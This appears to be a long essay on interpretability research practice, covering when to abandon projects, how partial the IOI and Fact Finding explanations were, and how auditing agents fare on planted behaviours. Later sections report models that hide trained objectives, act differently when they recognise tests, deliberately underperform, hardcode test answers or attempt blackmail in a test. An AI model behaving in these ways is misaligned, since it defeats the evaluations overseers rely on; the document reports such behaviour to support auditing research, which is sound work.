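The same calculation gives a general rule for ordering steps. Let step A take time t_A and fail with probability q_A, and likewise for B. Doing A first takes t_A + (1 − q_A) × t_B on average, and doing B first takes t_B + (1 − q_B) × t_A. Doing A first is faster on average exactly when q_A ÷ t_A is larger than q_B ÷ t_B. Comparing neighbouring steps this way puts any number of them in order.

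This calculation assumes that a failure shows up only when the step is finished. Steinhardt also considers failures that are equally likely to appear at any moment, as when a researcher can watch a training run going wrong. The ratio to compare is then

−ln(chance of success) ÷ time

which is about 1.02 per day for the check and 0.18 for the training run, so the check still comes first. In closer cases the choice can flip. One of Steinhardt's examples has a 30-minute task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance. The short task should come first if failures appear only at the end, and the long one if they can appear at any time.

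Testing a step on a small scale first is often better than just reordering the steps. Steinhardt suggests downloading a few thousand examples and reading some of them before building a large dataset. Half a day with a much smaller model may expose the same problem as a five-day training run. He calls this de-risking, and recommends doing it for every part of a project, as far as possible, before completing any of them.

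#### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and Steinhardt says the numbers in his examples are made up. This matters less when the steps differ greatly in length. In the example above, the check should come first as long as it has more than a 6% chance of ending the project. But when two steps are about the same length, their order depends entirely on the guessed probabilities.

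The sums also treat the steps as independent. If the check and the training run depend on the same doubtful assumption, passing the check makes the run more likely to succeed, so the researcher should revise the odds before going on. A quick test of that assumption may be better than doing either.

The most serious problem is that quick checks can be wrong. In an early version of the IOI work, an ablation wrongly made the heads that detect repeated names seem almost unimportant. Suppose the half-day check wrongly stops one in five of the projects that deserved to pass. The average project then takes 0.5 + 0.48 × 5 = 2.9 days, and its chance of success falls from 24% to about 19%. Each success therefore takes 15.1 days of work, compared with 14.6 for a perfect check. Wrongly dropping some ideas barely slows a researcher who has a long list of equally good ones, but someone with one unusually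 good idea loses a fifth of its chance of success.

Exploration also fits the model badly, because it has no fixed series of steps or known end. A failed step may have a substitute, and an unfinished project may still be interesting. Steinhardt acknowledges that researchers often ask how interesting a problem they can solve, rather than whether they can solve a particular one, but doesn't think this changes the principles much.

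Steinhardt's evidence is his own experience. He made little progress for more than a year before adopting this approach, and afterwards completed a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also contributed.

### Some dead ends on record

Published accounts of abandoned interpretability projects are rare and usually lack a day-by-day record. One such account is *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, in which an independent researcher on sabbatical describes three projects he dropped within half a year.

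In the first, he asked whether language models multiply by adding logarithms. He found a direction in the activations that tracked the logarithm of a number, which looked like strong evidence, but ablating it had no significant effect. He also found no sign of the circular structure that earlier work had reported for addition. He later gave reasons why models were unlikely to multiply this way. For instance, logarithms are awkward to compute with the simple functions these networks use. If he had spent half an hour on that argument at the start, he would probably have lowered his expectations, though it wouldn't have settled the question.

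The third project was a new kind of sparse autoencoder that is much easier to train. He reduced its error by 10%, but he was not convinced that its features were good enough to justify more time, and he had other things to do. He stopped much sooner than Google DeepMind's team, which had also been improving a metric without being sure what the improvement meant.

The second project was about how networks memorise facts, and he began it even though Nanda had told him the problem was "cursed". Nanda had worked on it himself in *Fact Finding* (2023), where he, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They isolated five MLP layers that did this with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes, but mostly failed to explain how those layers did it. Nanda later judged that the project had been a good idea at the outset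 but that its results were fairly negative. He still found the results useful because they helped persuade him to move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely.

The independent researcher trained a small network on random true-or-false facts and found that it stored about two bits per parameter. He later learned that this was a standard result, so a literature search might have saved him some work. But the experiment also gave him a possible reason for the difficulty, because the network seemed to exploit coincidences among the facts it was given. If so, there may be no human-readable rule to find.

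Knowing why an approach failed is more useful than knowing only that it failed. Steinhardt points out that someone who says "I tried X and it didn't work" has usually tried a tiny fraction of the possible versions of X. If they know why their version failed, they can avoid others that would fail for the same reason, or notice one that wouldn't.

Researchers also abandon lines of inquiry for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Daniel Tan describes six months of work on mechanistic interpretability that made little progress. Tan mentions a lack of mentors and collaborators, poor self-management and mediocre research taste, but thinks the biggest problem was motivation, which a two-day rule would not have helped much.

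These accounts probably make dead ends look more orderly than they are. A commenter on the three abandoned projects observed that all three had code and a write-up, though most failed projects don't get that far, and asked about the ones that had ended earlier.

### Leaving too soon

Frequent switching leaves less time for new work. If a researcher needs two days to read the background, set up the code and get a feel for the data, switching problems every three days leaves only one day in three for new work. Switching every ten days leaves eight days in ten. Nanda warns that people who keep switching learn nothing, and that beginners who do this never learn how to get unstuck. He also says that some readers need the opposite of his advice about rabbit holes, because they already abandon things too easily or never start.

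Changing the approach usually takes less work than changing the problem, because the data, the code and most of the background knowledge remain useful. This is a good reason to try a second and third approach before leaving the problem, in line with the rules for short projects.

Discouragement is a poor reason to abandon a line of inquiry. Steinhardt argues that neither "this doesn't seem like it will work" nor a loss of enthusiasm after a few failed attempts rules an idea out. When he feels pessimistic, he looks for an argument that the idea *can't* work. If he looks hard and doesn't find one, he often ends up more optimistic than before.

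Some questions also become easier after people have left them. Many researchers turned from single neurons to sparse autoencoders because many neurons respond to unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders can, and they used those neurons to trace circuits. There has also been some progress on factual recall. Researchers have found neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond to particular entities, even under aliases, misspellings and other languages. Activating one such neuron was usually enough to make the model treat the entity as present. The results were weaker in the other models they tried, and finding these neurons explains little about how the model looks up an athlete's sport.

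Someone may return to an abandoned question later. They will want to know what the last person tried, on which model, and why they stopped. An hour spent writing this down before leaving could save them weeks.

### Do time limits favour easy findings?

A researcher who limits each question to two weeks, with one two-week extension, will always drop a question that shows no sign of progress until its sixth week, however important the answer. Nobody would notice the loss, because everyone who tried the question would report that it had led nowhere, and quick successes on other questions would make the limit seem wise.

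Google DeepMind's team describes a good project that it says might have gone nowhere if the researchers had insisted on definite tests from the start. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic supported the study, which began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, then noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to measure how much the model was behaving like the Assistant. This led to definite tests, such as whether holding the model at the Assistant end of that direction made it harder to manipulate. DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's team can safely relax the limits on open-ended exploration because, unlike most researchers, it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to find.

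Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends long-term, uncertain research in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. He thinks open-ended exploration is disproportionately good at producing breakthroughs, and that full understanding of neural networks is worth pursuing even though it may be impossible. But he also wants frequent feedback from increasingly strict tests of proposed circuits. As a sign of progress, he says his team can now explain behaviours about as complex as IOI with roughly half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the 2022 IOI circuit had more than two dozen whole heads of 64 channels each. The comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained special models to be easier to interpret. One commenter suggested calling a research programme promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, even if its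 results look very limited now.

History offers some support for patience. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford notes that people once dismissed neural networks themselves as a dead end. He also credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, a different design from the transformer. Probably no one could have predicted that two weeks into the work. Richard Ngo, commenting on the Google DeepMind team's advice, asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance what their theories would be good for. These examples are all successes, however, so they show that patience sometimes works but not how often.

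Google DeepMind's team accepts that the objection may be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected work the field needs. They think some researchers should do it, but that too many already do because they enjoy it. They also describe the two-week limit less strictly in their reply than in their main advice. In the reply, researchers consciously decide after two weeks whether to continue, and may do so if they still have ideas or see signs of progress. If their approach has failed, they may spend the next two weeks on a different approach to the same hard problem. This partly answers the objection, because a series of short attempts can add up to a long investigation. It doesn't help with questions for which every approach needs months to produce any results, but the team allows longer limits for such work, such as developing new network designs.

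The closest thing to measured evidence comes from another field. *Exploit or Explore?*, an economics paper, studied how large structural biology laboratories divided their effort among hundreds of thousands of attempts to find the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. In simulations without exploration, the laboratories produced substantially less work and received substantially fewer citations. This supports spending some effort on uncertain projects to learn how promising they are, which is also the purpose of short trials. But those laboratories could tell whether they had found a structure, while an interpretability researcher who stops after two weeks often can't tell how close the answer was.

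## When a partial explanation is good enough to write up

Nearly every explanation that interpretability researchers publish covers only part of a behaviour, and they have no agreed threshold for how much is enough. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share even a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". It is more useful to ask in which respects an explanation is partial, and whether the write-up claims only what the explanation covers.

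### Four ways of being partial

A partial explanation may reproduce only some of the behaviour, so that the proposed mechanism, run on its own, does less well than the whole model. It may also hold for only some inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats every mechanistic explanation as limited in this way, because it concerns a particular behaviour on a particular distribution of examples. An explanation may also lack detail, for instance by naming a layer without describing what its neurons do. Or it may be of limited use for predicting what the model will do next or for changing the model.

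An explanation can do well in one respect and poorly in another. An exact copy of a network reproduces its behaviour on every input but doesn't explain how the network works. The formulas for the permutation networks describe individual neurons, but combining permutations doesn't require a neural network.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This showed them that the 0% was misleading, even though they knew very little about how the model recognises a test.

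### The IOI circuit's three criteria

Wang and colleagues proposed three numerical criteria for judging a circuit. F(M) is the whole model's average logit difference between the right and wrong names, and F(C) is the same average when everything outside the circuit C outputs only its mean value.

A circuit C is *faithful* to the full model M if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F is the logit difference. The 26-head circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

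*Completeness*, the test that the backup heads prompted, compares the two after both lose the same heads K:

|F(M without K) − F(C without K)| should be small for every K

*Minimality* requires that, for every head in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads such that removing the head after removing K noticeably changes the circuit's score.

The 87% is less impressive than it looks. It compares two averages, so errors on different sentences can cancel. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 2 and 5 and the circuit's are 5 and 2, both average 3.5 and the circuit gets a perfect score despite being off by 3 on each sentence. One of the paper's peer reviewers raised this problem. The average values substituted outside the circuit also come from sentences with the same template, so they still carry information about grammar. The test therefore measures how well the circuit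 chooses between two names, but not how well it predicts that a name comes next.

Wang and colleagues also tried a circuit with half as many heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. The two circuits differed in completeness. When the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, only the smaller circuit fell well short of the model. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, both circuits did about equally badly.

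All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but the test was easy to pass. The least important heads changed the score by about 1% of the original logit difference, or 0.04 logits, and the researchers could choose K separately for each head. The result shows that each head matters in some circumstances, but not necessarily when the model is intact.

### What happened when people tested it further

One of the paper's authors later applied causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces internal values with values from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should not affect the model's performance. The first version of the test left all the MLP layers working, since the paper had made no claims about them, and kept 50% of the logit difference. The second version preserved only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit, and kept 22%. The drop suggests that the MLP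 layers carry a lot of information from one head to the next.

The results also varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 2.13 logits in both versions, around averages of 1.85 and 0.83. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the wrong name had the higher logit in about one sentence in five in the first version and one in three in the second.

The circuit was more useful for making predictions. Wang and colleagues used it to find sentences with a second "Mary" that raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. One author found sentences of this kind after thinking for about an hour. However, the team acknowledges that someone could have found them without the circuit. The team's three-step description (find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other) is also only enough to predict that something will go wrong.

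Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on similar sentences that add a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. The circuit beat the model by a wide margin, whereas a faithful circuit should get worse along with the model.

| Test of the IOI circuit | Share of the model's logit difference |
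| --- | --- |
| Original faithfulness test | 87% |
| Causal scrubbing, MLP layers free to act | 50% |
| Causal scrubbing, only direct links between heads | 22% |
| Faithfulness test, right name appears twice | 129% |
| Faithfulness test, right name appears three times | 259% |

The scores above 100% come from the way the test works. The circuit includes the connections that carry the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition. It has no such connections for a second "Mary", because the original sentences never contained one. Replacing everything outside the circuit with averages hides the second "Mary", so "John" is the only repeated name the circuit can detect, which makes the task easier for the circuit than for the whole model. In the whole model, by contrast, one of the steering heads splits its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

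When Nainani and colleagues restored ten connections from the second "Mary", the circuit's logit difference fell from 2.72 to 1.62. This is much closer to the low score expected for a confusing sentence, though somewhat below the model's 2.12. They didn't need to add any heads, so the list of heads generalized to new sentences much better than the three-step description did. They also partly explained why the model usually handles these sentences. Two steering heads attend mainly to the second "John" even when "Mary" is repeated too. The order of the names also matters, since the model's logit difference was 2.83 when "Mary" came first and 1.20 when "John" did.

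The choice of names matters even in the original templates. Another researcher ran GPT-2 small on every sentence that the paper's templates and word lists allow with the names in one order, about 9 million in all. The model preferred the wrong name in 1.3% of them, but the errors were very unevenly spread. When Lisa gave something to Katie, the average logit difference was 0.02, so the model had almost no preference. When Lisa gave something to anyone else, it was 1.82. The three steps don't depend on who the people are, so the explanation doesn't account for this difference. That omission matters to someone studying the model's failures, but not to someone who only wants to know how it usually succeeds.

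#### What the paper was entitled to claim

The evidence supported the claim that, on average, these 26 heads account for most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name in sentences from 15 templates. Separate evidence from the heads' weights supported the claim that the name movers copy names. The evidence did not show that the three steps describe how the model does the task in general, or that the circuit was complete.

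Wang and colleagues were open about most of this. In the abstract, they described the failed completeness test as "remaining gaps in our understanding". They also admitted that they did not understand the role of the MLP layers or why the steering heads attend where they do, and listed checks on the repetition-detecting heads that they had skipped for lack of time. The conference's programme chairs may have prompted some of this caution, since they asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and for changes to overstated claims. The paper was well worth publishing with those gaps, and some of them, such as the negative heads, became research topics of their own.

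### Publishing a negative result

Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* (2023) had a less satisfying ending. The team studied how MLP layers store more facts than they have neurons, using athletes' sports as a test case. They isolated five MLP layers in Pythia 2.8B. The input to these layers is roughly the sum of the representations of the athlete's first name and surname, and a linear probe can read which of three sports the athlete plays from their output. The team then tried to explain how the layers turn that input into that output.

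The simplest hypothesis was that single neurons recognise full names. A neuron that computes

max(0, [first name is Michael] + [surname is Jordan] − 1)

outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. To save neurons, each one would serve several athletes. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan, but such errors would wash out over many neurons.

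Three of this hypothesis's predictions failed. One was that the five layers work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them did serious damage. The team considered this weak evidence by itself, because a later layer might merely rely on some fixed change that an earlier layer makes. Another prediction was that the same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, there was almost no correlation between the neurons that mattered for different facts, except for two facts that were both years.

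The other failed prediction was that the neurons feeding the output should combine the names themselves. The team measured this with

excess = activation for Michael Jordan − average for other Michaels − average for other Jordans + average for everyone else

A neuron that activates only when both names are present gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while one that adds up evidence from each name gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The neurons that feed the output directly produced only about 23% of the total excess for a typical athlete, so earlier neurons must have done much of the combining. The team warned against relying too heavily on the experiment because it was complicated and involved many subjective choices.

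The next hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a distinctive code, and later layers look the code up. If the early layers only scramble, a probe should do no better than chance at identifying the sport from them, then suddenly succeed at later layers. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from 50% on the names alone, where guessing would give 33%. The early layers also responded more strongly to known athletes than to made-up combinations of names, which a pure scrambler would not do. The team dropped the pure version. A weaker version, in which the early layers mostly scramble but also pass on some information about the sport, fitted the evidence, but the team said it was extremely hard to falsify and did not present the fit as a success.

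The team gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person, far beyond the two-week limits it later recommended. By then it had reason to expect little from further work. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone guess what George Brett plays, so a network has to memorise each athlete's sport, and there may be no simpler rule inside it to find.

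The team could still report where the lookup happens, which explanations fail and why, and one interpretable neuron. That neuron responds more to baseball players than to other athletes, and removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.17 to 0.28. However, it also responds to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links". The team advised others to treat the early layers as a lookup table and study how later layers use their output. It also noted that 1,500 facts were few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five layers, so many explanations could fit.

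Even this unusually frank report omitted some experiments. Its summary mentions that a small network trained on arbitrary pairs of numbers was no easier to interpret, but readers couldn't find the experiments behind that claim. The team explained that it had left them out because the results were all negative. Yet those results were some of the best evidence for the report's pessimistic conclusion, because the researchers knew all the data for that network.

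In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) still call the mechanisms of fact storage unclear. They construct MLPs that store a given set of facts instead of analyzing a trained one. This can show how an MLP could store facts, but not which method Pythia uses.

### How much understanding is enough?

Nanda's team moved away from complete reverse-engineering, but Leo Gao drew a different lesson from the field's difficulties. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, but the programmer can be misled for a long time, whereas a real debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future AI systems will differ from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will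 stop working.

Gao's standard is very demanding. One test he favours replaces a model's activations with values simulated from the written explanations, then checks whether the model still performs well. He says every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests he and his colleagues can devise. He therefore wants researchers to adopt stricter tests gradually, and the field to reward a more rigorous result even if it looks no more impressive than an older one. His own team replaces everything outside a circuit with averages over all kinds of text, which removes the help that the IOI circuit got from its templates.

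A commenter on the essay doubted that the goal makes sense. The commenter argued that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question about the model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If good but imperfect answers are acceptable, the commenter added, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one.

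In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team asks only for enough understanding to succeed on a proxy task. A proxy task is good if success on it would change the researchers' minds about whether they had made progress towards their goal. The team thinks ambitious reverse-engineering should face the same kind of test.

#### Success without understanding

A method can, however, succeed on a proxy task for reasons unrelated to understanding. The team's own example is a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, some steering directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested and made it more likely to attempt blackmail in the test scenario. Several others stopped the mentions without making blackmail more likely. A researcher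 who scored the directions only by whether the model mentioned being tested would have rated them all equally good.

Critics developed this objection further in 2026. One argued that proxy tasks put interpretability research at a disadvantage, because it has to do the extra work of looking inside the model and then compete with methods that skip it. The projects that survive are those that beat the simple methods, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) probably makes the most useful version of the case. It doesn't reject proxy tasks, but argues that success on one set of prompts gives no grounds for expecting success elsewhere unless researchers specify what quantity they measured, which interventions they tried and what must stay the same in the new setting. *From Mechanistic to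 Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, because even perfect descriptions of a network's parts won't add up to an explanation of the whole if researchers divided it into the wrong parts.

Google DeepMind's team answers part of this well by pointing out that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. Another such task is predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving someone. The team suggests guarding against poor proxies by repeatedly asking how the task could fail to reflect the real goal, and by testing on different data. A supporter writing in April 2026 added that researchers have limited time with current models and need feedback now, but considered it an unsolved problem how to notice when a proxy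 stops tracking the goal. Barez and colleagues also list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

The ambitious side has the same problem, because faithfulness is a proxy for understanding. The IOI circuit scored 259% on it because the test supplied the answer. Causal scrubbing is harder to satisfy by accident, but it still tests an explanation on inputs that somebody chose. So the choice is mostly about how easily a proxy can be satisfied for the wrong reasons.

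How much understanding a write-up needs depends on its claim. To claim that a direction revealed hidden misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5, researchers need a successful intervention and good evidence that the misbehaviour was not a side effect of it. If they claim that the method will work on the next model, they need a reason to think that model represents tests in a similar way. For this second claim, Gao is right that partial understanding may fail when people most need it.

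### Matching the claims to the evidence

Researchers usually believe a result by the time they write it up, but their readers start with different priors. Suppose the main experiment's result has a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.08 if it is false, a ratio of 10 to 1. That result would raise a researcher's confidence in the hypothesis from 50% to 91%, but a sceptic's from 5% to only 34%.

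The sceptic also has to consider that a bug, or a flattering choice of examples, would have produced the same result either way. If they put the chance of that at 20%, the likelihoods become

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 if the hypothesis is true

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.264 if it is false

The ratio falls to about 3 to 1, and the sceptic ends up 14% confident. A more dramatic result would hardly help, because the ratio can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Anything that lowers the 20%, such as published code or a replication with a different method, may persuade the sceptic more than another striking experiment. Researchers tend to underrate such evidence because they watched the experiments run and trust their own code.

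Random examples help for the same reason. Suppose an explanation of a neuron fits only 30% of the cases where the neuron is active. Someone who looks through 50 of those cases will find about 15 that fit, more than enough for a convincing figure. But the chance that ten randomly chosen cases all fit is 0.3^10, or about 1 in 170,000. Hand-picked examples still help show readers what a claim means, so a write-up can include both kinds and label them.

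The wording of a claim should also match the kind of experiment behind it. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | The information is readable there | Whether that layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The intervention works under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* mechanism, or works against new attacks |
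| A particular change would have made the model refuse one prompt that it answered | The change would have worked in that run | Whether it would work for other prompts |

They find that papers often describe evidence from the top row in language that belongs to lower rows. "Controls", "computes" and "the circuit for" all imply causation, and a limitations section does not correct an overstated title. For IOI, "a circuit that carries most of the preference between two names in these templates" is clumsy, but it shows readers how far the evidence goes.

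*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* distinguishes contributions to method from contributions to understanding, and the baselines a write-up needs depend on which it offers. A researcher who recommends a new method has to compare it with the simplest alternatives, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. An explanation of a behaviour needs, above all, a prediction that could easily have failed. The team adds that the prediction should not be entirely in interpretability's own terms. "Steering with this vector increases blackmail" is better evidence than "this feature affects other features and its top examples are about tests", because a reader can check it without accepting the researcher's labels.

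Rival explanations that the experiments didn't rule out also belong in the write-up. Joshi and colleagues compare them to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Naming the remaining rivals and the experiment that would distinguish them gives the next researcher a place to start.

Readers need to know how sure the researchers are of each claim, since one paper often mixes solid results with guesses. *Fact Finding* follows its main experiments with a note on how the result might mislead, and calls its overall picture a "best guess". Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. This estimate is useful because a reader who saw only the successful cases would expect a much higher success rate. To report such a number, researchers need to count their failures as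 they work.

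## How people and AI agents perform when the answer is known

Most interpretability projects end without anyone learning whether the researchers reasoned well. People rarely check later whether a hypothesis the researchers dropped was true, and one they kept may have survived only because nobody ran the right test. To score the reasoning, evaluators need to know the answer in advance. They can train a behaviour into a model and ask others to find it, build a small network from a known program, or use a question that other researchers have already answered.

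### Finding a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, a blind test of whether people can discover what is wrong with a model. One group trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. The objective was to exploit known biases in reward models, which are separate networks that score a language model's answers during training. These biases lead reward models to give some features of an answer more credit than they deserve.

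Four teams that knew none of this investigated the model. Between them they used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team that did not have them failed.

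The game shows that people can find a planted objective, but it provides little evidence about how much looking inside the model helps. The interpretability tools may have led teams to the right training documents, or the documents may have been enough by themselves. Finding out would require comparing teams that all had the data but had different tools. Even the evidence that the data mattered comes from very few teams. If one team was bound to fail and the data made no difference, there was still a one-in-four chance that the failing team would be the one without data.

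People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI agent as often as they like. In July 2025 *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that solved the same game in 13% of its runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

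That is a big improvement, but smaller than expected if runs were independent and the pooling step always selected a right answer when there was one. In that case, n runs would succeed with probability 1 − 0.87^n, which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. So either the agents tended to get stuck on the same wrong ideas, or the pooling step sometimes missed a right answer.

Later games gave mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one from 2025 in which investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a game in which one researcher was given five models, three of them trained to misbehave. Working with an auditing agent, the researcher classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary flagged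 only one of the three misbehaving models. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always described the bad behaviour correctly, but it lost this evidence when it summarised about 2,100 conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The game was easy in one respect, because nobody had trained the models to hide what they were doing.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

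AuditBench is a larger collection of such games. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a bias against AI regulation, and trained each into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which differ in how the model learned the behaviour and how it learned not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second language model to write many text openings for the investigated model to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's internals were less effective. They helped somewhat when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession, but helped little or not at all otherwise. One of them, meant to steer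 the model towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Steering often produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued.

In other runs, the agent had good evidence but didn't see what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. The agent read summaries that described exactly this behavior, but concluded that the model was sycophantic.

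At the end of each AuditBench run, the agent lists ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. An agent that lists the right hypothesis and nine wrong ones scores as well as an agent that has ruled out the nine, so the benchmark measures whether agents think of the right hypothesis but hardly measures whether they can discard the wrong ones.

Planted behaviours may also be unlike natural ones. Average success ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will also help with those that arise in ordinary training.

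### Agreement with published explanations

Circuits that people have already explained can also serve as an answer key. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used six published circuit analyses, including two of IOI. They told an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 which heads and MLP layers belonged to each circuit, and asked it to work out what each component did. In every round, the agent reviewed its latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and chose the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component. A second language model then judged whether the agent's final description matched the published one.

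The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a version of Claude that received one fixed batch of results and had to answer immediately, so stating and testing hypotheses did not improve its performance on this measure.

Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the measure. The published answer may be wrong. For example, earlier work had described head 2.6 in the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The measure also doesn't account for how the agent arrived at its answer, so a lucky guess counts as much as a careful investigation.

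Claude already knew one of the answers. When the researchers asked it directly about the IOI circuit, it listed the attention heads by number and described their roles. During the investigation, it never mentioned that it knew the circuit and mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader of the logs could easily have missed this.

To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy on IOI barely changed until the shuffled share passed about 70%, and then fell sharply. An agent working purely from memory would not have been affected, so this agent did use the results. Below 70%, it may have stayed accurate by recognising real patterns despite the noise or by filling in the gaps from memory.

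They also propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Groups of interchangeable heads score close to 1, and badly mixed groups score below 0. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. On a task about coloured objects, even the published groups scored only 0.02, which suggests that some of the human explanations are less precise than they appear.

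### Circuits built from known programs

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of memory by using 84 small transformers that implement known programs, such as counting or sorting. Software turned each program into a transformer, and further training made the weights look more natural without changing what each part did. The researchers could therefore write a correct description of each of the 163 components.

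The agent observes a component, states a hypothesis, plans an intervention to test it, writes and runs the code, and accepts or rejects the hypothesis. It gets three attempts per component. For 17 of the components, people also rated whether the hypothesis followed from the agent's observations and whether the planned test would check it.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
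| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis follows from observations (0 to 2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Plan would test the hypothesis (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Right category for the component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Right description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that strong models usually propose well-grounded hypotheses but struggle to validate them. The ratings, 1.94 for hypotheses and 1.24 for plans, support this with two qualifications. A "grounded" hypothesis only has to fit what the agent saw, which is a much weaker requirement than being true. The two ratings also use different criteria, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that planning is harder.

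Removing the testing stage lowered the share of correctly described tasks by 1 to 14 percentage points, and removing the observation stage lowered it by 2 to 18. Looking carefully at the start therefore helped about as much as testing.

An agent can also be right without having tested anything. On 31 of the circuits, the researchers gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, the same materials but no prescribed steps. It described the tasks as accurately as their own agent did. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, relied on observation in 12, and worked out the task from the examples in the other four, without loading the network.

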